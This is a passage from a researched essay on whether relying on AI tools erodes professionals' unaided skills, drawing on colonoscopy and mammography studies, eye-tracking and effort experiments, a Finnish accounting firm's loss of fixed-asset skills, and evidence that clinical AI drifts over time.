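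The Yokohama researchers note in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers are small and that the share of patients with any advanced growth did not differ significantly (4.1 per cent with CADe and 4.7 per cent without). The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, large enough that a doctor hardly needs software to see them. The researchers think it more likely that the patients in the two kinds of room differed in some way that the matching missed.

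The counts in their reply make one part of Henry and East's case look weak. Doctors found almost as many high-grade adenomas (the kind closest to becoming cancer) with CADe as without it, 72 versus 79 in groups of equal size. The percentages in the exchange, 3.0% and 4.6%, differ more, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and doctors using CADe found more small ones. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. Doctors found 16 with CADe and 31 without it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about one time in 25.

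If the researchers are right that the matching failed, however, their own main result is less certain. One matched group had nearly twice as many cancers as the other, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. If the mix of patients in the non-CADe rooms changed over the three years, that could have kept the ADR there higher than it would otherwise have been. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether AI-supported detection prevents cancers.

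### Testing doctors after the AI has gone

Pedersen and colleagues followed the Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using CADe, and analyzed 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more instead of ADR. Norway's endoscopy registry records this finding without waiting for a laboratory result.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
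|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors are the relevant comparison for the Polish group, and their rate barely changed. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from about 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as bad as the Polish result. Three of the six improved and three got worse. The less experienced doctors had a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have masked some harm from the software. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

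Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors did their unaided colonoscopies in the same weeks as their aided ones, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after CADe was no longer available. An effect that fades once people stop using the software would appear in Poland but not in Norway. If so, the effect is unlikely to be a loss of skill in the ordinary sense, and a long break from the AI might restore performance when alternating days with and without it would not.

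The Norwegian result also gives some reason to doubt that regular unaided work protects people's skills. The doctors had no scheduled days without CADe during the middle phase, yet their unaided performance afterwards was about the same as at the start. The Polish doctors had such days throughout, and their unaided ADR fell. I don't take this as evidence that alternating between aided and unaided work does harm, because the studies differed in their software, patients and measure of detection.

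Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues have a more favourable result for doctors who trained with CADe, but with only six endoscopists.

Budzyń and colleagues asked for randomised crossover trials, where each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. None seems to have appeared by October 2026. The ACCEPT trial was still under way early that year, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), but it can't answer the question by itself because its doctors alternate between working with and without AI. To test whether alternating protects their skills, researchers would need to assign some doctors to use AI every day, some to alternate and some to work without it, then compare how they all perform without it.

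## Is it skill, attention or effort that is lost?

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas with the detector off may have lost some of her ability to recognise them. Or she may recognise them as well as ever but search less of the screen, because months of waiting for the detector's marks have changed where she looks. Or she may know how and where to look but put in less effort when the detector is off. Her detection rate falls in all three cases, so the rate alone can't show which explanation is right. The answer matters because AI-off sessions should help much more in some of these cases than in others.

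| | Skill fades from disuse | Looking habits change | Effort drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast unaided work gets worse | Over months or years | Probably over days or weeks | Within minutes |
| What would restore it | Practice, with correction | Feedback on where one looks, or a long enough spell without the AI | A reason to try, or a break from the AI |
| What AI-off sessions should do | Protect the skill, if there are enough of them | Help only if people search differently when the AI is off | Perhaps little, since these sessions are when people try less |

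These predictions come from reasoning about each explanation, and no study has tested them against one another. The explanations overlap, since someone who searches lazily for long enough will presumably get worse at searching. The Polish decline came so quickly that a change in habits or effort fits it better than a loss of skill through disuse.

### Losing a skill while still doing the job

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue that a skill can go unused even while its owner keeps working, if a machine takes over the part of the job that exercised it. They draw on research showing that skills decline after disuse, and more so for tasks that demand mental effort than for mainly physical ones. AI aids take over mental work in particular. They recognise patterns, weigh possible outcomes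 and often point the user to an action. The researchers therefore expect AI to erode skill more than older automation did.

The argument is plausible, but its last step is a prediction. In 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect the user's own skill. Their main example of skills going unused while people stay in the job is Casner and colleagues' study of Boeing 747 pilots, which tested each pilot only once. It is also unclear how much mental work an AI aid takes over. An endoscopist with a detector still watches the whole video and decides what to remove. If she searches as carefully as before, she gets nearly as much practice as she used to.

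Macnamara and colleagues also explain why people might not notice their own decline. A surgeon back from a year of leave knows he is rusty, but one who has spent the year operating successfully with an AI assistant has little reason to wonder how well he would have found his way around the anatomy alone. A radiologist may likewise overrate her ability to measure a tumour or tell two similar abnormalities apart. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes a related problem among trainees, which it calls "autopilot performance". They produce far better work with AI than they could alone, and it is easy to mistake this for learning.

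If experts don't notice that their unaided skill has declined, a scheme that lets people choose when to practise unaided will miss many of those who need it. But Macnamara and colleagues offer this unawareness as a possibility to investigate, and they have no data comparing what experts believe about their unaided skill with how they perform.

### Particular skills and general abilities

Even if AI use erodes skills, it may not affect more basic abilities. In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues, including Macnamara, distinguish skills, which people learn for a particular task, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which they use in every task. They expect people to lose skills that they hand over to AI entirely, but they are less worried about the basic abilities, because these are so hard to change. Years of research on "brain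 training" have found that people get better at the exercise they practise and at little else, so handing work to AI may not weaken an ability like working memory much either.

That inference is reasonable but not certain, because an ability could be hard to improve and still easy to lose. Cash and colleagues mention that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, so they leave open what effect decades of AI use, or AI use in early childhood, might have.

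If skills are specific, people have to practise the task they want to stay good at without AI. Writing emails unaided every Friday would not maintain a radiologist's ability to read scans. But a professional who has lost a skill probably still has the attention and memory to relearn it.

Cash and colleagues also stress that the effect depends on how people use the AI. They describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised new mathematics with one of two AI tools or with none. Students whose tool would solve the problems for them did better than the no-AI group during practice but worse on a later test without AI. Students whose tool acted like a tutor, probing what they knew and filling gaps, did no worse than the no-AI group on that test. A hospital or firm might get some of the benefit of withholding AI by changing what the AI gives people. However,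 the students were learning something new, so this may not hold for experts maintaining an old skill.

### Where people look

Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people, about half of them novices, as they watched colonoscopy videos and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Each participant watched the same 29 clips twice, three weeks apart, once with a detector's boxes drawn on the video and once without.

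The detector marked polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds, but participants took about as long with it (2.9 seconds) as without it (3.0 seconds). They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, but mistook normal bowel for a polyp more often with the detector (a median of six times, compared with four without it).

Participants' eyes also moved less, with the median distance their gaze travelled over the screen falling from 249 to 233 cm, or about 6 per cent. In the clips that contained no polyp, where people should have been searching throughout, it fell by about 11 per cent. Troya and colleagues interpret this as reduced effort, with participants "presumably waiting for a bounding box to appear". The boxes may instead have drawn people's eyes and held them there. Because participants found nearly every polyp in both conditions, the experiment could show little about whether the narrower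 search did any harm.

Above all, these eye movements happened while the detector was on. Zhou, in a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, cites the experiment when discussing the Polish decline but notes that it doesn't address how exposure to a detector affects endoscopists afterwards. A change in looking habits could explain worse unaided work only if the narrower gaze persisted after the detector was turned off.

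Where endoscopists look does seem to matter a great deal. In the EYE-SIGHT trial, described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, researchers randomised 400 patients to a usual colonoscopy or to one in which an eye tracker gave the doctor feedback on her gaze. Doctors found adenomas in 53.3 per cent of patients with the feedback and 39.2 per cent without it. That gap is more than twice as large as the Polish decline, so a change in gaze could in principle account for all of it. (Some of the gain may have come from effort, because a doctor who knows that a device is following her eyes has a reason to concentrate.)

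A narrower gaze isn't always worse, either. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read mammograms with and without AI while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. With AI, they spent more time looking at actual lesions and their overall accuracy improved, according to Technology Networks, though reading time did not change significantly. Here too, the researchers compared aided with unaided reading and did not test for a lasting change.

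Researchers have begun to record endoscopists' gaze during live procedures. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) includes 43 segments of live colonoscopy with a detector and 37 without. A larger study of this kind, with 52 planned participants, has finished, according to its trial listing on Syfrah, but no results seem to have appeared. To find out whether habits change, researchers would have to record the same doctors working without a detector twice, once before they had ever used one and again after months of use.

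### Trying less hard

People may also search less thoroughly because they know that help will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, using an imitation of breast screening in which a reader searches the image alone and then again with the computer's marks. Their 52 participants, who were not radiologists, looked for clusters of tiny calcium specks, a possible sign of cancer, in 100 artificial images, with and without computer marks to follow. The 48 participants with usable eye-tracking data covered less of the image in their first, unaided search when marks were to follow than when they had no computer help.

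This supports the worry that readers try less hard on an unaided first read. Du-Crow and colleagues did not find that the less thorough search worsened detection, since participants were about as good at finding the clusters that the computer failed to mark. However, participants looked at every image again once the marks were up, which may have made up for a careless first look.

The largest experiments on effort tested what happens after AI help is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone had 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It had been given the correct solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and these participants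 did the last three problems alone. The control group worked alone throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

| Final three problems, no AI for anyone | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
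|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could solve three by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more people who were weak at math remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they instead screened everyone with a pretest taken without AI. The exclusion rates were then about equal, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

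Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so disuse can't explain these results. Reduced effort is one possible explanation, since people skipped more problems after losing the AI, but skipping accounts for only part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved about 71 per cent of the problems they attempted, while the control group solved about 83 per cent.

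The rest could be missed practice. The control group had just worked through a dozen fraction problems, seeing the right answer after each mistake, while many in the AI group had been copying answers. If that explains the gap, the experiments show people failing to improve, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling and tells us little about experts. Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the reading experiment, where the gap was about as large as in the first fractions experiment, because five questions are unlikely to teach an adult to read better. That suggests a loss of effort, though the two groups were too small to settle it.

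How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. However, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with, even though the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly.

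Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. One is that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary work feels slow and tiring. The other is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of. They measured neither, but if either is right, AI-off sessions would probably help, because regular unaided work would remind people how long a case takes and show them that they can do it. The sessions won't help if people try less only because they see unaided work as second-rate or unimportant.

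These results are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in a clinic. The participants earned a flat fee and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, whereas a doctor's mistakes can harm a patient. Liu and colleagues also tested people on only three problems, immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have disappeared by the tenth problem if the test had continued.

### Why clinical studies can't yet separate the explanations

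Very few clinical studies measure unaided work after a period of AI use, let alone look for the cause of a decline. Heudel, Crochet and Filori, in *AI in medicine* (2026), reviewed research up to August 2025 and concluded that evidence of deskilling is scarce but consistent across specialties. Of the four examples in their summary, only the Polish colonoscopy study measured how doctors performed without AI after using it. Heudel and colleagues call it a randomised trial, but the comparison that showed the decline was observational. In their radiology and pathology examples, people followed wrong AI advice while the AI was on, which may show automation bias but not a loss of skill. The fourth example concerns disuse unrelated to AI. British laboratories that examine cervical cells lost 80 to 85 per cent of their cases when screening switched to a virus test, but that figure measures the fall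 in workload, not how well the remaining staff did the work.

The Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies have since measured unaided work, and neither found a decline. The Polish researchers did not measure motivation, gaze or the ability to recognise an adenoma, but a Medscape article, reposted in HIFA's *Dr Bot* (2025), reported that the Polish researchers had observed clinicians becoming "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible". That could explain their result, but their data can't confirm it.

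A hospital whose doctors did get worse could narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. It could tell them that a colleague would review the videos of their unaided colonoscopies. If detection recovered within days, low effort was probably to blame, because people rarely relearn a skill that quickly. It could track their eyes to see whether they still searched the edges of the screen with the detector off. It could also show them archived still images of growths in plain view, where searching hardly matters, and ask which growths were adenomas. Doctors who failed that test while trying their best would have lost some of the skill itself, and extra unaided practice, with someone to correct their mistakes, makes the most sense for them.

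## Do accountants and analysts lose skills to their tools?

In 2015, a small group of accountants in Finland found that they could no longer do part of their job without the software that had been doing it for them. The evidence on other analysts is mostly warnings and surveys, and hardly anyone has measured how well they work unaided.

### What happened when the software went away

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described the accountants in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and drew on more interviews for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The accountants work for a firm of nearly 1,000 people that keeps the books for other companies. Part of the work is accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation.

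Finnish rules make this complicated because a company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts. A client might record €20,000 of depreciation on a machine in its accounts but only €15,000 for tax. If nobody keeps track of the €5,000 difference, the mismatch grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The regulations give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

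The firm bought specialised software for this. Accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences between accounts and tax, and produced a report that matched the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to likely questions from the tax office. It was not AI in today's sense. According to the 2018 paper, the firm used the software for over a decade, a figure that Scientific American repeats, but the more detailed 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

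Managers removed the software, although it worked properly, because they wanted all the firm's accounting on one central system. They didn't realise how much of the fixed-asset work it was doing. The new system had no special functions for that work, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. They had asked for some features in advance but couldn't list everything they needed, because they didn't know everything the old software did. The managers left out one function as a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the one that allocated the depreciation differences.

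After the software was removed, nobody did the allocations by hand. Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. In several cases, the accountants also didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation. When the head of the unit asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report. The employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date had disliked the decision to remove the software and left soon afterwards.

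The firm hired consultants from the software's supplier to trace the missing amounts. The accountants studied the tax rules, wrote manuals and attended courses, which managers now made compulsory. They could still open old client files in the discontinued software, so they compared its past results with their own calculations, which gave them practice. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

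### How many people lost a skill?

The 2023 paper counts four employees who experienced "skill erosion" first-hand, but its definition includes failing to develop a skill. According to the 2018 paper, one of the four had never done fixed-asset work before the software arrived, so hers is a case of never-skilling, and at most three of the four lost a skill they once had.

The researchers arrived after the software was gone, so they relied on people's memories of their earlier skills. The missing allocations are firmer evidence, since outsiders noticed the errors. But a badly planned changeover also contributed to those errors, and the researchers had no similar firm that kept its software for comparison.

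Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review earlier research, which has mixed results. Some studies found that auditors who had long used computerised decision aids knew less about their field, while a study by Sayed found no deskilling among users of general business software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest the results may differ because some systems only advise people and others carry out the whole process.

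### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a feedback loop. Fixed-asset accounting is tedious, so people gladly rely on software that does it well. Because nothing goes wrong, they become complacent and pay less attention. Their skill then fades, which makes the manual work harder and the software even more attractive.

The interviews revealed three ways the accountants had become less attentive. They stopped following what the software did, although it had a help function that explained its calculations. They stopped keeping up with tax law, and one remembered tuning out during training because the software would handle any changes. They also stopped checking the results. One copied the software's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office, even though the accountants were legally responsible for these reports.

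In a second loop, the software freed up staff time and caused no visible problems, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. They had made one person responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others, but they only encouraged everyone else to attend and never tested anyone's fixed-asset skills.

As long as the software works, nothing in either loop shows that the accountants' skills are declining. Their output stays good because it no longer depends on those skills. When asked whether relying on the software had worried her, one accountant said there was no danger because it worked.

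The loop is a plausible account of this firm, but the researchers built it from the same interviews it explains. Four practitioners at two other accounting companies later found it convincing, which is some reassurance but doesn't test whether one step causes the next. The model also lacks the numbers needed to estimate how much manual work would stop the decline.

Periodic manual work might break the loop by making people pay attention again, and managers would see who was struggling. Because the software was so reliable, the firm could easily have arranged for each accountant to prepare one small client's report by hand every year and check it against the software's version. The firm never tried this, so the case is evidence that skills were lost, but not that withholding the software would have prevented the loss.

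The accountants also had few errors to catch, since the software hardly ever made any. A language model makes more mistakes, and seeing them might keep its users more alert than these accountants were. But people in the flight-simulation experiments missed most of a computer's failures even when they were frequent. An unreliable tool also makes practice harder to mark, because the tool's answer may be wrong.

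### What knowledge workers say about their effort

The best-known evidence on AI and office work is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The 319 participants, who all used generative AI at work at least weekly, gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had made various kinds of thinking more or less effortful. They reported critical thinking in about 59 per cent of the examples.

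| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts and ideas | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Solving problems | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 16% |

(The remaining answers were "about the same", and each row leaves out tasks to which that kind of thinking didn't apply.)

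Reports of less effort were least common for judging quality, presumably because people now have the AI's work to check. Judging quality matters most for catching AI errors, yet over half the answers about it still reported less effort.

People who trusted the AI more with a task were less likely to say they had thought critically about it. On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, after adjusting for other factors. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds. This fits the accountants' story, but it doesn't show that trust reduces thinking. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little thought.

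The survey also can't show that anybody lost a skill, because Lee and colleagues didn't measure performance with or without AI. They point out that people who report "less effort" might be doing as much critical thinking as before but finding it easier with the AI's support, handing some of it over, or just doing less. Someone who checks a contract in half the time may be getting careless, or may be checking it just as well with a better tool.

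The participants' explanations are more useful for designing a remedy. Of the 319, 58 described difficulty checking the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Unaided work with feedback might help them. Another 44 said they lacked time, including a salesperson who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota. More practice wouldn't solve that problem, and a session without AI could make it worse. Only 13 mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think critically, though others may care about this without having mentioned it.

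Lee and colleagues also argue that saving critical thinking for important tasks is risky, because people who never practise on routine ones may be unprepared when it matters. That would be a reason to do some low-stakes work without AI, but the argument rests on older ideas about automation, and the survey didn't test it. The survey also didn't focus on professional analysts. Only 35 participants worked in business and financial operations, and almost three-quarters of all participants were under 35 years old.

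Measured evidence on analysts is very hard to find, and no published study seems to have compared the unaided work of intelligence analysts, financial analysts, lawyers or forecasters before and after a long period of AI use. Liu and colleagues measured unaided performance, but in online volunteers doing fractions and reading questions. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which summarises a research workshop, describes causal tests of how AI affects critical thinking as still in progress.

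### Why a decline is harder to see than in medicine

The adenoma detection rate works as a measure because every endoscopist does much the same procedure hundreds of times, and a laboratory can confirm each finding within days or weeks. Analysts have no comparable rate. One week an analyst may assess whether a government will survive the year, and the next week whether a company can pay its debts, so a drop in quality is hard to distinguish from a run of harder questions.

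The outcome may also take years to arrive. A lawyer may learn that she misjudged a clause only if the parties have a dispute, and most contracts never lead to one. Even then, one bad result is weak evidence about her skill. Similarly, an analyst who gives events a 70 per cent chance should expect three in ten of them not to happen.

Forecasters are easier to assess because someone can later score their predictions, but detecting a decline takes many predictions. If an analyst who makes 20 yes-or-no predictions a year drops from 80 to 70 per cent accuracy, she will get about 14 right instead of 16. Chance alone often moves the total by two, so one year's results would not reveal the decline. The meaning of the Polish colonoscopy study is still in dispute, even though it had 1,443 unaided procedures to compare.

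On many questions, experts never agree on the right answer. Two competent lawyers can read the same clause differently, and two economists can disagree about why a currency fell. A supervisor can judge whether a report is well argued, but the quality of the argument is a poor guide to what the analyst could do alone, because an AI can help a weak analyst produce a well-argued report.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on product development, describes companies that use AI to generate ideas and then test them on AI-simulated consumers. A team can go through many rounds of this without learning whether real customers agree with the simulated ones. The paper predicts that lost judgement will stay hidden until a new kind of problem requires it, but does not measure any such loss.

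Accounting is one of the easier fields in which to notice lost skills, because balance sheets have to match and a tax office checks the reports. Even so, the Finnish firm discovered the loss only after it had removed the software. An intelligence unit or a law firm with no such outside check could presumably go much longer without noticing.

### Would withholding AI help analysts?

No published trial seems to have periodically withheld AI from analysts and compared them with colleagues who kept it. In an unaided first read, an intelligence analyst would write down her conclusion, how likely she thinks it is and her main reasons before consulting the model. Her manager could later compare these notes with what happened.

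Some indirect evidence supports delaying the AI's answer. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations when the system made them do something first, such as wait for its answer, than when it only gave an explanation. The experiment tested performance with the AI on, so it doesn't show that the delay preserved unaided skill. Other researchers leave the AI on and try to make people more critical of it. *It makes you think* (2025), for instance, evaluates short written prompts that challenge users to think about the AI's output.

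Writing the assessment first also gives an analyst less practice than it seems to if AI has already chosen and summarised the documents. She practises drawing a conclusion from the evidence in front of her, but doesn't practise finding that evidence or noticing what the summary left out. To practise those skills, she would have to search for and read the sources herself, which would take up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

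## Which unaided skills are worth keeping?

An analyst who finds and reads the sources herself stays in practice, but she could have spent that time on something else. Whether she spent it well depends on whether anybody would miss the skill, and people have given up many skills without missing them. The economist David Autor (2024) lists farriery, typesetting and spell-checking among the kinds of expertise that once earned good money and are now antiquated or automated. People also normally depend on skills they lack. In passages from The Atlantic reprinted in Bownds (2025), *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives the classic example of the pencil, which no single person knows how to make because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others.

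Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, responded to the Polish colonoscopy study by asking, "So what? Is that important?" (Rosenbluth, *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, New York Times). He pointed out that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart or lungs without a stethoscope, as doctors commonly did in the 1700s, and that this does no harm.

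The objection holds even if AI is imperfect. If a doctor finds more adenomas with a detector than she ever found alone, her patients are better off, even if she would now do worse without it. She could spend the hours of unaided practice on procedures that no software can do, and any patient she examines without a helpful detector faces a higher risk of a missed adenoma. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) also says there is not much evidence yet of widespread deskilling.

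One weakness of the objection is that people choose its examples with hindsight. Losing the skill of typesetting looks harmless because the replacement worked. The stethoscope is also a poor match for a polyp detector, since a doctor using one still has to decide what the sound means, while a detector suggests the answer.

Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital London who co-wrote an editorial on the Polish study, asked in the New York Times, "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" He said an algorithm may perform worse as conditions change after its training, so people need to oversee it for as long as it is in use. Even a change in the overhead lighting can make its results less accurate.

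### How clinical AI drifts

Ahmad is right that clinical AI can drift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found this in Google's mammography software. They ran it in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023, using cut-offs chosen on 2016 data. It would have called back 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human readers. The software still ranked mammograms by risk about as well as before, but the cut-offs no longer suited the women and machines of 2023. The team reviewed the figures after about two weeks and adjusted the cut-offs, which lowered the rates to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

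In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems that nobody altered for 18 to 24 months. He measured how often each system gave a higher risk score to a patient who had the condition or outcome than to one who didn't (a result of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss). All four got worse, with the biggest fall from 0.86 to 0.79 and the smallest, which could be chance, from 0.84 to 0.82. Their estimates of the size of each patient's risk became inaccurate earlier, and that decline tracked missing and late data more closely than changes in the patients. All four systems belonged to one organisation, and Kopanitsa doesn't name them, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

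*High Time for Pathology AI* stresses that drift isn't inevitable. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines software that scores more than 5 million US veterans for their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. The software showed no significant drift until the pandemic. From 2016 to 2021, however, the share of patients it rated high-risk who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent.

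This evidence supports only part of Ahmad's argument, because exposing most of this drift requires counting results over many patients rather than expert judgement. If software gives a patient a 20 per cent risk and she stays well, her doctor learns almost nothing about whether the figure should have been 12 per cent. Unaided skill matters more when the doctor can see the software fail, as in Ahmad's example of the lighting.

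But counting can also depend on unaided skill. The London team could compare the software with human readers who worked without seeing its output. If those readers had relied on the software, their recall rate might have risen along with the software's. A hospital therefore needs some people who can do the task independently, but this doesn't justify keeping every user of the software in practice.

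### What makes a skill worth keeping

Which skills are worth keeping depends partly on how often people must work without the AI. Wachter himself warned that during the current transition a doctor used to AI may move to an employer that doesn't have it. Even when a hospital has the software, it may not work on every patient. Kelly and colleagues' counts imply that about 7 per cent of women would still have needed a second human reader because the software couldn't process their mammograms. Drift can also take a system out of service. According to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a model for detecting sepsis gave 43 per cent more alerts early in the pandemic, and its users temporarily disabled it.

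Cyberattacks are rarer but disable many more systems at once. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide, and hospital staff went back to paper. Unaided skill is useful in such an emergency only if the rest of the work can continue, and a radiologist who can't open the scans can't use the ability to read them without AI.

Outages may still matter less than errors the AI makes while it is running. Because of her lost skill, the hypothetical endoscopist missed adenomas in two more of every hundred patients who had them when the detector was on, and in ten more when it was off. If the detector is off 5 per cent of the time, outages account for 0.5 of the extra misses per hundred such patients (5 per cent of ten), and ordinary aided work accounts for 1.9 (95 per cent of two). Outages would cause most of the extra misses only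 if the detector were off more than a sixth of the time.

An unaided skill is more worth keeping if people who lack it can't see the AI's errors. Anyone who can read will notice when dictation software types nonsense, but if a detector fails to mark a growth, only someone who can spot the growth unaided will catch the error. The Finnish accountants' errors fell between these cases, since the balance sheets eventually failed to match.

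How much relearning time matters depends on how much warning people get. A supplier may give months of notice before withdrawing a product, while a cyberattack gives none. If staff could relearn a skill in an afternoon, a hospital can let it lapse and retrain them before a planned change. At the Finnish firm, it took about two years before the accountants were clearly improving, which is longer than almost any notice period.

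The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it. An accountant can correct an error in last year's tax return, but a doctor who missed a growth can't go back and remove it before it became cancer.

All of this treats a skill as a means to some result. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, draws instead on debates about what education is for. It argues that people should avoid losing certain "fundamental" skills, so using a language model to write one's first academic essay is wrong in a way that using a pocket calculator is not. In professional work, the idea is most persuasive for skills that other skills depend on. For example, a doctor may never need to write a case summary by hand, but writing one may be how she notices that the symptoms don't fit.

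### Does the person still add anything?

If the AI does better alone than with a person checking it, the usual reason for keeping the person's skill is much weaker. Three recent comparisons had conflicting results.

In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists judged mammograms alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their verdicts. In a French study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists received mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the third comparison, a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a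 language model from 2023.

| Task and measure | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, junior radiologists: cancers found | 54.8% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| Same study: cancer-free cases cleared | 83.6% | 82.4% | 75.4% |
| Mammograms, French study: breasts judged correctly | 84.5% | 80.8% | 74.0% |
| Written cases: median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The physicians in Goh's trial would probably have scored higher by handing in GPT-4's answers, and nobody tested why having it didn't help them more. The junior radiologists barely changed their verdicts after seeing the AI's, although it found far more cancers than they did, along with more false alarms. In the French study, radiologists improved on the AI's work but did worse than colleagues who read the mammograms without AI. A hospital can't assume that any of these patterns will apply to it, so it has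 to compare its own staff with its own software, at the cut-off it plans to use.

Even when software outperforms a person, the two may catch different cancers. In records of 115,973 British women, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software flagged 54.1 per cent of cancers, including those found only in the following three years or so, while the first human reader flagged 43.7 per cent. The software cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3 versus 95.2 per cent). When the team simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the software, the new pair caught 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had caught.

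A simulation can't fully predict what people will do when they disagree with the software. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had 22 readers arbitrate such disagreements. The final decisions were about as accurate as those of two human readers. The arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct warnings about cancers that doctors found only later.

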